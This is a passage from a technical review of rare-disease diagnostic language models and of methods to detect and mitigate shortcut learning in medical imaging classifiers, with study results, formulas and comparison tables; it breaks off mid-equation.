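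Access to the database raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 21.0% to 41.4% on 5,213 published cases described by coded symptoms. Without the database, the model did worse than Exomiser, an older program that matches symptoms to diseases and is not a language model, which scored 27.0% on the same cases. Retrieval can also inflate scores, because a database of published variants may include the ones reported in the test cases.

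### Whether specialist models help doctors

Chen and colleagues also tested RaDaR in a randomised trial. They assigned 84 physicians to use either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR, and 76 completed the trial. Each physician diagnosed five rare-disease cases without help and then reconsidered them with the assigned tools.

Without help, the two groups of physicians got 11.5% and 13.3% of the cases right. The first group's accuracy rose to 28.0% with internet search, and the second group's rose to 49.4% with internet search and RaDaR. The difference of 21.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7) is unlikely to be due to chance. The trial shows that physicians did better with RaDaR and internet search than with internet search alone, but the first group was not allowed to use any language model, so a general-purpose chatbot might have helped just as much.

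RaDaR also made some mistakes harder to catch. Physicians who used it reported high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for those who did not.

The evidence for RareSeek-R1 is weaker. Nine physicians read 110 records, then read them again two weeks later with the model's answers, which drew on the database. Accuracy rose from 37.6% to 54.5% among junior physicians and from 57.6% to 67.0% among senior ones. No group reread the records without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the cases a second time.

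Every patient in both studies had a rare disease, as did all 113 patients in another test, in which RaDaR reviewed medical records visit by visit. In 61% of cases, RaDaR listed the eventual diagnosis before any doctor had recorded a suspicion of it. The model could suggest up to ten diseases at each visit. Because the test included only patients with rare diseases, it could not show how many healthy people or patients with common illnesses would have received an alarming list of rare ones.

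The RareLens screening model detected 77.8% of rare-disease patients and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others. In the test data, 82% of the patients it flagged had a rare disease, but rare diseases made up about 27% of the whole collection. If 5% of patients had a rare disease, only 39% of those flagged would have one. The model's AUROC was 0.917, slightly better than GPT-5's 0.905. If the rare cases came mostly from published reports and the common ones mostly from hospital records, both models could have used differences in writing style to help tell them apart.

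### Which comparisons isolate fine-tuning

Only a few of these comparisons hold everything but the training constant.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| DermCase models before and after training | Fine-tuning |
| Public models before and after RareSeek-R1's training stages | Fine-tuning |
| RaDaR's smaller model with and without synthetic cases | Fine-tuning data |
| RareSeek-R1 with and without its database | Retrieval |
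| RareSeek-R1 and GPT-5 | Fine-tuning, original model and probably size |
| RaDaR and DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning, original model and size |
| OpenBioLLM and Llama 3.3 | Fine-tuning and version of the original model |
| RaDaR and DeepRare | Fine-tuning, original model, input and tools |
| RareLens and GPT-5 | Number of models and a trained way of combining them |
| Physicians with and without RaDaR | Access to any language model |

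The comparisons that isolate fine-tuning, or the data used for it, all favour targeted training. They are strong evidence that broad pretraining does not make targeted training unnecessary for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They provide less evidence about the largest general-purpose models, which these teams did not fine-tune. Stronger models have since overtaken GPT-5, so RareSeek-R1, which outperformed GPT-5, may not outperform the best current models.

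Fine-tuning on rare diseases teaches a model facts about those diseases, but it also teaches the format of the cases and a way of working through them, so comparing the same model with and without fine-tuning doesn't show which of these helped. RaDaR's smaller model seems to have gained from both. It improved on diseases that were absent from its training, which can't be due to new facts about them, and synthetic cases helped most with diseases that had no real cases, which extra practice alone would not explain. Researchers could measure the two effects by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same number of common-disease cases in the same format. If the copy trained on rare diseases still did better on them, the difference would come from what it had learned about those diseases.

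## Finding shortcuts before a model is used on patients

RareSeek-R1's written reasoning revealed its reliance on earlier treatments. An X-ray classifier gives only a score, which doesn't show what cue produced it. Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis there. Researchers have therefore developed tests that look for shortcuts directly.

The main dispute is whether such tests can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Most can't, because they check a cue that the tester names in advance. A few don't need a named cue, but they usually show only how large the problem might be or which patients it affects, and a person must still work out the cause.

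### When the tester can name the cue

A chest X-ray model may encode a patient's age without using it to make a diagnosis, so finding age information in the encoder's output doesn't show that the model relies on it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) test for this reliance by varying how much age information a model encodes and measuring whether its fairness changes.

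Researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on the NIH X-rays, and gave each network a second output that predicted the patient's age. They could make the encoder represent age more clearly by strengthening the corrections from this second output, or make it discard information about age by reversing them. They tried 25 settings and trained five networks at each.

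The team then took two measurements from every network. First, they froze the encoder and trained a simple age predictor on its output, so a large error meant that the encoder held little information about age. Second, they measured fairness by calculating how much the true and false positive rates changed with the patient's age. If networks with less information about age are consistently fairer, the use of age is probably causing some of the unfairness. Brown and colleagues count the use of age as a shortcut when it makes the model less fair without improving its accuracy much.

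| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Skewed by age | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced by age | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means networks with less information about age were fairer. The test therefore detected a weak shortcut in the original data, a strong one in the skewed data and none in the balanced data. The skewed data also raised the average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90, so a developer who looked only at that score would have preferred the less fair models.

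Results from Brown and colleagues confirm that finding age information in a model's encoder is not enough to show that the model uses age as a shortcut. They compared networks that predicted age about equally well, with errors of about nine years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on skewed data.

The result is less clear for a skin-disease model that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the encoder represented age strongly, but changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. However, the correlation between age information and fairness was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that was treated as evidence of a shortcut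 for effusion. The method also requires each patient's age, does not measure how much harm a shortcut does, and can mislead when some groups are small.

Another approach is to change the cue in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave's team did when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays by hand. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) automate this for attributes such as sex and race. Their image generator converts an X-ray into a compressed code, removes as much information about the attribute as it can, and then produces a synthetic version of the X-ray, called a counterfactual image, for each value of the attribute. A statistical test checks whether the model's diagnoses differ between these versions.

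On synthetic data, the method flagged 96.1% of biased models but also flagged 22.0% of fair ones. If one model in five were biased, only about half of the flagged models would actually be biased. On two collections of real chest X-rays, it flagged about 96% of strongly biased models and 15% of the least biased.

The method assumes that the generator changes the attribute and nothing else. If most women in its training data had an enlarged heart, the generator might also enlarge the heart when converting a man's X-ray into a woman's. The diagnostic model would be right to change its answer, but the tester would take the change as evidence of bias.

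### When the tester knows where the disease should be

Testers can run a masking test without suspecting a particular shortcut, but they need to know which part of the image should contain the evidence. They cover that part and check whether the model still gives the right diagnosis, much as Asadi's team removed the X-rays from exam questions.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection. They trained separate models on complete images, images with the lungs removed and images of the lungs alone. They made each cut both along the outline of the lungs and along a rectangle around them, because an outline still shows the lungs' shape after the lungs are removed.

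When the whole rectangle covering the lungs was removed from both the training and test images, the AUROC was still at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the rest of the image must have contained other cues. In a sample of images without lungs, a radiology resident found only two of the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

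These results show that the dataset contains cues outside the lungs, but not that an ordinary model uses them. To check this, the researchers tested models trained on complete images on masked ones. For all five conditions, the models did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. This is good evidence that they relied on other parts of the image, though not all of those parts are irrelevant to the diagnosis. An effusion can extend beyond the outline of the lungs, and scores for the lung-only images rose considerably when the researchers kept the whole rectangle around the lungs.

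A model can also pass a masking test and still use a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. Doctors look for signs of it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. When the images didn't include the disc, the AUROC fell to 0.58 or below, as it should if a model relies on the disc. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in one of the two groups of patients, a model trained on the disc alone reached an AUROC of 1.0. It seems to have responded to the size of the visible area, and disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

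Saliency maps have the same limitation. These coloured overlays show which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction, and a doctor judges whether they are the right parts. Sourget and colleagues made theirs with SHAP, which covers patches of the image and measures how the model's output changes. They chose it because an earlier comparison had found it better than gradient-based maps on medical images that contained shortcuts.

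The maps showed that pacemakers contributed to the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, which is a plausible shortcut. In images without lungs, however, they highlighted areas near the edges for no apparent reason. In the glaucoma images, they highlighted the disc, which would reassure a doctor even if the model were only responding to its size. Maps may also miss a cue that is spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise. They can therefore help to identify possible shortcuts, but a reassuring map is weak evidence that a model is sound.

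### When the tester has only the dataset's records

Datasets often come with records about each image, such as its date and dimensions. A developer can screen all of these records for possible shortcuts without first suspecting a particular one. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a tool for this screening developed at Johns Hopkins University with the FDA. It examines the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

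The tool gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains when the attribute A is known. Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. If the disease affects how the image looks, the researchers train a separate network for each diagnosis, so that the network can't infer the attribute from signs of the disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high.

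They audited 25,331 images of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection, with every lesion labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

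The year and the image's dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or clinic. Networks could recover the original dimensions even though the researchers had resized every image to the same format. A fairness check limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three riskiest attributes.

If malignant and benign lesions were equally common, a utility of 0.05 would be roughly equivalent to a yes-or-no cue that matched the diagnosis 63% of the time. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues gave the training images an artificial mark with the same utility as the real attribute, then reversed the mark's link with the diagnosis in the test images. The AUROC fell by about 0.2, which is close to a worst case because the mark was perfectly detectable and the link reversed completely.

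*Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, compared the method's warnings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models. The method reliably identified artefacts that were almost invisible but biased the models. The audit can also find cues that few people would think to check. In intensive-care records, for example, a missing temperature reading was highly detectable.

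However, an audit can only test attributes that someone has recorded. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics, one of which treated mainly high-risk patients. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. An audit might detect the difference in cameras from the image dimensions, but it would miss the rulers unless someone had noted which images contained one. Marks that doctors draw on the skin must also be recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a model that produced 40% more false positives when such marks were present. An expert must also decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or legitimate medical evidence.

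Patient records can also help test a pretrained encoder before anyone fine-tunes it. ShortKit-ML is a free software package that examines embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces. It combines more than 20 methods for detecting attributes such as sex, age and race, and counts how many methods flag a problem. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these methods on embeddings from two chest X-ray collections.

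On the CheXpert images, six to eight of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex, depending on the encoder. But three of the 13 always reported a shortcut, even in artificial data that contained none. Without those three, the count falls to between three and five out of ten. One of the three is an explanation method that looks for the smallest part of an input sufficient to produce the prediction. Cajas and colleagues note that such methods work poorly for cues whose appearance or position varies, such as the wires of a heart monitor.

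Requiring several methods to agree reduces false alarms but can miss a strong signal. On the artificial data, false alarms disappeared when at least seven of 12 methods had to agree. Only six of 13 methods flagged sex in RAD-DINO's embeddings of the MIMIC-CXR images, which would not have met that standard. Yet a simple classifier recognised sex from those embeddings almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99. Simple classifiers missed race, but several other methods flagged it. A developer who used only one type of detector could therefore miss an attribute that another would find.

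Even a correct alarm shows only that the information is present, which is a reason to test whether the fine-tuned model uses it as a shortcut.

### When the tester has no list of suspects

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, estimate the harm from shortcuts without identifying any of them. They shuffle the pixels of every training image at random, so that no anatomy remains, and train a new copy of the network on the result. For written records, they shuffle the words and letters. If the network still predicts the diagnosis, it must be using something that survives shuffling, such as the proportion of dark pixels. The researchers assume that these features reflect how a hospital collected the data and won't work elsewhere, so they subtract the network's advantage over chance:

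estimated external AUROC = ordinary AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

They then compared the estimates with real external tests. The table shows seven of the 11 comparisons.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Shuffled data | Estimate | Real external test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert X-rays, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
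| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, to predict readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the ordinary test overstated the external AUROC by 0.20, while the estimate understated it by 0.04. The method was most useful where the ordinary score was most misleading, as with COVID-19. The ordinary score was closer to the external AUROC for the model trained on CheXpert.

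The largest error, 0.18, was for ECGs. This may be partly because some of the information that survived shuffling was also useful on external data. A network trained on shuffled ECGs scored 0.60 on shuffled ECGs from the external collection, while the average for all the datasets was 0.52, barely above chance. A disease can change the overall brightness of an image or the strength of a signal, and the method wrongly counts such changes as bias.

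The estimate can also be too high, which is more dangerous. This happens when a model relies on a cue that depends on position or shape, because shuffling destroys such cues. If every X-ray had the same metal marker but its position differed between sick and healthy patients, the shuffled images would not show the difference. A good estimate therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut. If the estimate is poor, the developer still has to work out what to fix.

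Automatic subgroup search can help a person find the cause of a model's errors. The software groups test cases with similar embeddings and reports the groups in which the model makes the most errors. Someone then looks at those cases for a common feature. Cajas and colleagues cite two such methods, GEORGE and Domino, which can reveal hidden subclasses. On the NIH X-rays, for example, a successful search would separate collapsed-lung patients who have a chest drain from those who don't.

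Weak patterns are easy to miss. Cajas and colleagues tested a related clustering method on artificial embeddings of 1,000 cases. It found none of the shortcuts with an effect size of 0.2, half of those at 0.5 and all of those at 0.8 or above. A search can also find patterns that don't exist. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases at random, and the software divides 1,000 cases into 100 groups of ten. On average, about one group will have a miss rate of 40% or more by chance. A developer therefore needs to confirm any suspicious group on new patients.

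Software can also suggest cues that testers wouldn't expect. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a 2026 review, describes an image-text model, built on medical literature, that can check a dataset for bias one concept at a time. Testers don't have to list the concepts themselves, but the model can only check those it has learned. Doctors have words for a ruler or a pacemaker, but probably not for the noise pattern of a particular scanner, so the model could miss that pattern.

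Testers can also use counterfactual images without choosing an attribute to change, such as the patient's sex. The generator alters the image until the classifier gives a different diagnosis, and the tester looks at what changed. If a chest tube appears when the diagnosis changes to pneumothorax, the classifier may be using the tube as a shortcut. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* evaluated retinal images generated under a classifier's guidance. Eye specialists could hardly tell them from real scans, and the images contained clinically meaningful information.

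That realism may also conceal a shortcut. A generator that has learned what diseased retinas look like may add convincing signs of disease even if the classifier is responding to another change in the image, such as a slight change in contrast. The viewer would notice the signs but might miss the change in contrast.

### Why rare diseases are hardest to audit

All these methods become less reliable when a disease has few cases. Even the simplest question, how often the model misses the disease, is hard to answer. If the true miss rate is m and the test cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

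m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten cases, this gives 26%, so a model that found all ten could still miss about a quarter of future patients. (The 69% to 100% interval given earlier for sensitivity is two-sided, so it allows a slightly higher miss rate.) With no misses, 59 cases would bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 would bring it down to 1%.

These figures also assume that the test cases are a random sample of future patients. If all ten came from one specialist clinic, the bound would apply only to patients like that clinic's. Even in a random sample, a hidden form of the disease might not appear. If one patient in ten had it, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten test cases did.

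Looking for a shortcut requires dividing the cases further. Suppose five of the ten patients have a chest tube, and the model detects the disease in all five of them but in only two of the five without a tube. Sensitivity is 100% with a tube and 40% without one, but a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in six even if the tube had no effect.

The researchers who developed these methods report similar limits. Cajas and colleagues treat results as unreliable when the smaller of two groups has fewer than 20 cases. Ong Ly and colleagues had at least 866 samples in each training dataset, and their CT test used a single label for interstitial lung disease, which covers many conditions. Drenkow and colleagues grouped all skin lesions as malignant or benign, so their audit was unlikely to detect a cue linked to only one rare cancer. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a 2026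 review, excluded datasets with fewer than 100 public cases from its bias assessment because they would have been rated high-risk in nearly every category.

An audit of the training set can't measure how a model handles a disease that isn't in it. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports that the balanced accuracy of the best algorithm in the ISIC 2019 competition fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on more varied data, and that diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult.

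A tester can learn more from ten patients by editing their images than by dividing them into groups, because the tester can compare two versions of each patient's image. Suppose the model detects the disease in all ten X-rays, but in none of them after the tester digitally removes the chest tube. With 95% confidence, the same would happen in at least 74% of similar patients, which is strong evidence that the model depends on the tube. The tester should also remove something irrelevant of the same size to check whether the editing itself affects the diagnosis.

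This works only for a cue that someone already suspects. Subgroup search and shuffling don't require a suspected cue, but they need many more cases. For a rare disease, testers may therefore be able to confirm a shortcut they suspect, but they will probably miss one that nobody has thought of.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

As Ong Ly and colleagues note, joint principles from the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator state that training and test sets should not overlap and that developers should consider where and how the data were acquired. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also recommends reporting performance for relevant subgroups. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for prediction model studies, recommends describing how the development and evaluation data differ and reporting performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals.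 STARD-AI, the equivalent for diagnostic accuracy studies, covers details of the test data and how researchers considered algorithmic bias. Both standards concern what researchers disclose, and neither requires an external test, so a study could follow them and still include only ten patients with a rare disease. If the study reports that disease separately, a confidence interval would at least show how uncertain the result is.

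## Preventing shortcuts without losing rare diseases

If an audit shows that a model relies on a chest tube or a scanner's noise, developers can change the training data, the loss, the features that the network learns, or the way they fine-tune it. For rare diseases, a method is useful only if it makes the model rely less on the shortcut, keeps working at a new hospital, and doesn't make diseases with few cases harder to recognise. Most experiments test only whether the model relies less on the shortcut, and nearly all use common conditions, so the effect on rare diseases often has to be inferred from how the method works.

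### Changing the training data

The simplest method is rebalancing. Developers divide the training images into groups by diagnosis and cue, such as pneumothorax without a chest drain, and show the network each group equally often. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens tested this on CheXpert X-rays, which they selected so that the patient's sex matched the label for pleural effusion 95% of the time. After ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.79 on the standard test images but 0.46 on images that reversed the link between sex and disease. Rebalancing raised these scores to 0.88 and 0.84. To equalise the groups, the network had to see each image that broke the pattern about 19 times as often as each image that fitted it.

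Rebalancing against a known cue can also help a hidden subclass. The earlier hypothetical set of 10,000 X-rays included ten patients with a rare form of pneumothorax, none of whom had a drain. In ordinary training, those ten images carry 0.1% of the weight. If developers give equal weight to the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, the ten images share a quarter of the weight with the 99 common cases without a drain, so their share rises to 2.3%. If all ten patients had a drain, their images would share a quarter of the weight with the 891 common cases with a drain, and their share would be only 0.3%.

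The network still has only ten images of the rare form, and showing it each one 23 times as often makes them easier to memorise. Large networks memorised the few blond men in the weighted photographs that Sagawa's team used. Rebalancing also can't help a group that has no images, such as patients from other hospitals when one clinic supplied every case of a rare disease.

Developers can instead try to remove the cue from the images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes an earlier pneumonia project that standardised its X-rays and cropped them to the relevant region. This reduced the influence of bias on both familiar and outside test images, but the developers needed to know the likely shortcuts and adapt the processing to the task. Cropping can remove a metal marker beside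 the shoulder, but not scanner noise, which runs through the whole image. It may also remove diagnostic evidence, such as a bone abnormality that distinguishes a rare disease from a common one.

Synthetic images can supplement groups that have few real ones. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues used diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, to generate examples of under-represented conditions and patient groups. Adding these to collections of tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs improved accuracy in under-represented groups, especially on data from other sources. Hackstein and Bender's altered tissue images also improved performance when there were few positive cases.

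Developers can't rely on a generator to produce a form of the disease that was missing from its training data. If all ten images of a disease show a clinic's printed label, the generator may add that label to every new image and strengthen the shortcut. Developers could request images of the disease in the style of another hospital, but the generator would then have to separate the disease's features from the clinic's, a distinction the diagnostic model failed to learn.

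### Changing the loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps the images as they are but changes what training minimises. Instead of the average loss over all patients, it minimises the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over the cases i in group g

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, g for a group and n_g for the number of cases in it. In practice, training repeatedly raises the weight of groups with a high loss. The earlier example of 1,000 X-rays shows why this discourages a shortcut. The table compares a model that uses only the chest tube with one that always predicts a probability of 0.5.

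| Group | Patients | Loss using only the tube | Loss ignoring the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 300 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 200 | 1.22 | 0.69 |
| No pneumothorax, no tube | 480 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | 20 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| Average over patients | 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Worst group | | 2.77 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training favours the tube rule because the rule's average loss is lower. But the tube rule does so badly on 20 patients that group DRO favours even the model that ignores the X-ray over it.

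This sensitivity to small groups could help with rare diseases, but it also makes training fragile. If two of ten rare cases have the wrong label, their group keeps a high loss until the network memorises the errors. If all ten labels are right, a large network can memorise the images, and the group then has almost no influence on training. A hidden subclass gets no protection because nobody has defined it as a group.

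Boland and colleagues found little benefit from group DRO when they added artificial cues to CheXpert X-rays. They measured the gap in sensitivity between images where the cue agreed with the diagnosis and images where it conflicted. With a faint noise pattern that had a 95% link to the label, the gap was 0.94 after ordinary training and 0.99 after group DRO. With a small square that appeared in varying places, group DRO reduced the gap from 0.79 to 0.70. They used the method's recommended settings without tuning them for these images, so tuning might have improved the results.

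Logit adjustment corrects only for rarity. A classifier gives each disease a score, called a logit, and the gap between two diseases' scores is the logarithm of their predicted odds. The adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each disease's share of the training data, π:

adjusted score for disease y = s_y − log π_y

Suppose a common disease makes up 99% of the training cases and a rare one 1%. The adjustment raises the rare disease's score relative to the common one's by log 0.99 − log 0.01 = log 99, or about 4.6. If the common disease scored 3 higher before the adjustment, it now scores about 1.6 lower.

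A lead of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to one in favour of the common disease. Without the image, the odds were 99 to one. The image therefore raises the odds of the rare disease relative to the common one about fivefold. The adjusted score keeps that evidence and removes the starting odds.

The common disease is still more likely in this patient, so treating every adjusted score as a diagnosis would cause many false alarms.

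Logit adjustment leaves a shortcut in place because it changes every patient's scores by the same amount. Suppose all the rare cases used for training came from a specialist clinic, and the absence of the clinic's printed label adds 4 to the common disease's lead over the rare one. For a patient with the rare disease, the common disease might lead by 3 at the clinic and by 7 at a general hospital. Subtracting 4.6 from both leads puts the rare disease ahead by 1.6 at the clinic but leaves the common disease ahead by 2.4 at the general hospital, where the model still misses the patient. Kina and Petersen's correction for chest drains avoided this problem by adjusting images with and without a drain separately, but that requires a record of which images show a drain.

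### Separating the disease from the cue

Disentanglement acts on the features inside the network. In the version that Müller and Berens tested, the encoder produces two sets of features, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting the cue. Training then penalises any statistical dependence between them:

L = classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

D measures the dependence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Müller and Berens tried several measures, including distance correlation and mutual information, which are both zero only when the two sets are independent. They also tried adversarial training, which Brown's team used to make an encoder discard information about age.

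The table shows their main results for pleural effusion. The fourth column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the disease features, where 50% is chance.

| Method | AUROC, standard test | AUROC, link reversed | Sex recovered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 minutes |
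| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 minutes |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 minutes |

Models trained with rebalancing alone diagnosed effusion about as well as those trained with the best methods, although their features retained more information about sex. Adding distance correlation helped more on retinal scans, where the task was to find drusen (small deposits under the retina) and the cue was an artificial image filter. When the link between the filter and drusen was reversed, the AUROC was 0.74 after ordinary training, 0.90 after rebalancing and 0.98 with both methods. Scores after ordinary training varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.15).

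These results support combining the two methods when developers know the cue and it is strongly linked to the label. The benefits were generally smaller when the link was weaker. The study didn't test the models at a new hospital, and Müller and Berens warn that a model may come to rely on another cue when training prevents it from using the first.

Both diagnoses also had about equal numbers of positive and negative images. A dependence penalty could do harm when a disease has few cases. If all ten patients with a disease are women, every example of the disease also shows female anatomy, and the penalty may suppress the features of both.

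Distillation doesn't require anyone to record the cue in every image. Developers first train a network, the teacher, on a small set of images from which they have excluded the cue. They then train a second network, the student, on the larger contaminated set and penalise it for disagreeing with the teacher:

L = cross-entropy + Σₗ αₗ KL(student at layer l ‖ teacher at layer l)

A small classifier attached to each of several layers makes a prediction from that layer's features. The KL terms compare these predictions with the teacher's, and αₗ sets the weight of each layer.

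Boland and colleagues tested distillation on about 2,900 CheXpert X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. They trained the teacher on 20% of the images, which had no artificial cue, and the student on the rest, in which an artificial cue matched every label. They tested the student on X-rays from another institution, using the MIMIC-CXR dataset.

| Artificial cue | Sensitivity gap, ordinary training | Sensitivity gap, distillation | MIMIC AUROC, ordinary training | MIMIC AUROC, distillation |
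|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Square in a fixed place | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Square in varying places | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

A network trained without an artificial cue scored 0.74 on MIMIC-CXR, so distillation seems to have undone most of the damage. Because the cue matched every label in the student's data, the correction must have come from the teacher. Matching the teacher's predictions at several layers was important, since the sensitivity gap for the noise pattern was 0.83 when the student had to match only the final prediction.

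The gain held at another institution, but the cues tested were artificial and easy to exclude from the teacher's data. Performance fell noticeably when noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images. Developers can also train the teacher on images from another hospital, though this takes more images. A teacher trained on about 400 MIMIC-CXR images guided the student less well than one trained on about 140 CheXpert images.

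Distillation will be hard to use for a very rare disease. In an experiment on skin lesions, a teacher model trained on only 56 images still reduced the bias substantially. But a balanced set of that size includes 28 positive cases, which may be more than developers have. They would also have to divide their few cases between the teacher and the student, because the method keeps the teacher's images out of the student's training set.

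Developers can also train a model to use the relevant part of each image by marking that part instead of the cue. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of 21,165 chest X-rays with outlines of the lungs. During training, they made a heatmap of the areas in each X-ray that contributed most to the correct label. A second network learned to distinguish these heatmaps from real lung outlines, and the classifier's loss fell when the second network classified its heatmap as a real outline. Doctors don't need to supply outlines when they use the finished model.

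Batchuluun and colleagues report that the models focused more on the lungs and became more robust. They measured the share of the heatmap outside the lungs and how often rotating an image changed the diagnosis. Neither measure shows how a model will perform at a new hospital. This kind of training can discourage a model from using a marker beside the shoulder, but scanner noise and many chest drains also appear within the lungs. The outline must also include every place where a rare disease might be visible. If it covers only the lungs, training may teach the model to ignore an important change in the spine.

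### Keeping what the pretrained model knew

Some methods limit how fine-tuning changes the network. Jabbour's team, for example, froze the encoder before training on skewed data. In last-layer retraining, developers instead fine-tune the whole network on the biased data first, then freeze the encoder and fit a new output layer to a small dataset in which the shortcut cue doesn't predict the label. This can work if the encoder has learned signs of the disease as well as the cue, as it had in Kina and Petersen's network.

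The small fine-tuning set needs to contain the shortcut cue. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, trained a network on chest X-rays marked with symbols that usually revealed the correct labels. They then fine-tuned the whole network on about 2,200 X-rays without symbols. Its AUROC was 0.012 on test images with symbols that pointed to the wrong labels, hardly better than the 0.001 before fine-tuning.

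The simple model that adds up weighted features suggests why. If the symbol never appears, its value is always zero, so training does not correct its weight. Training on X-rays in which the symbol appeared equally often with and without the disease would have corrected it.

Palepu and Beam had pretrained one network to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, and it relied less on the symbols. After the same fine-tuning, it scored 0.648 when the symbols were wrong. On ordinary images it scored 0.804, compared with 0.814 for the first network. Radiologists' reports don't mention the symbols, so representing them does less to help a network match images with text. The protection was partial, and the test had only 234 X-rays.

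Retraining only the last layer doesn't prevent overfitting to a rare disease. RAD-DINO's output layer has about 760 weights for each disease. With ten cases of a disease, many different settings of those weights could fit the training labels, including settings that rely on an irrelevant mark the cases happen to share.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, recommend training the output layer before the rest of the network. Fine-tuning usually starts with a random output layer, so the early predictions are poor and lead to large corrections throughout the encoder. In a simple model with an encoder B and output weights v, the slope of the loss for the encoder is

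∂L/∂B = (p − y) v xᵀ

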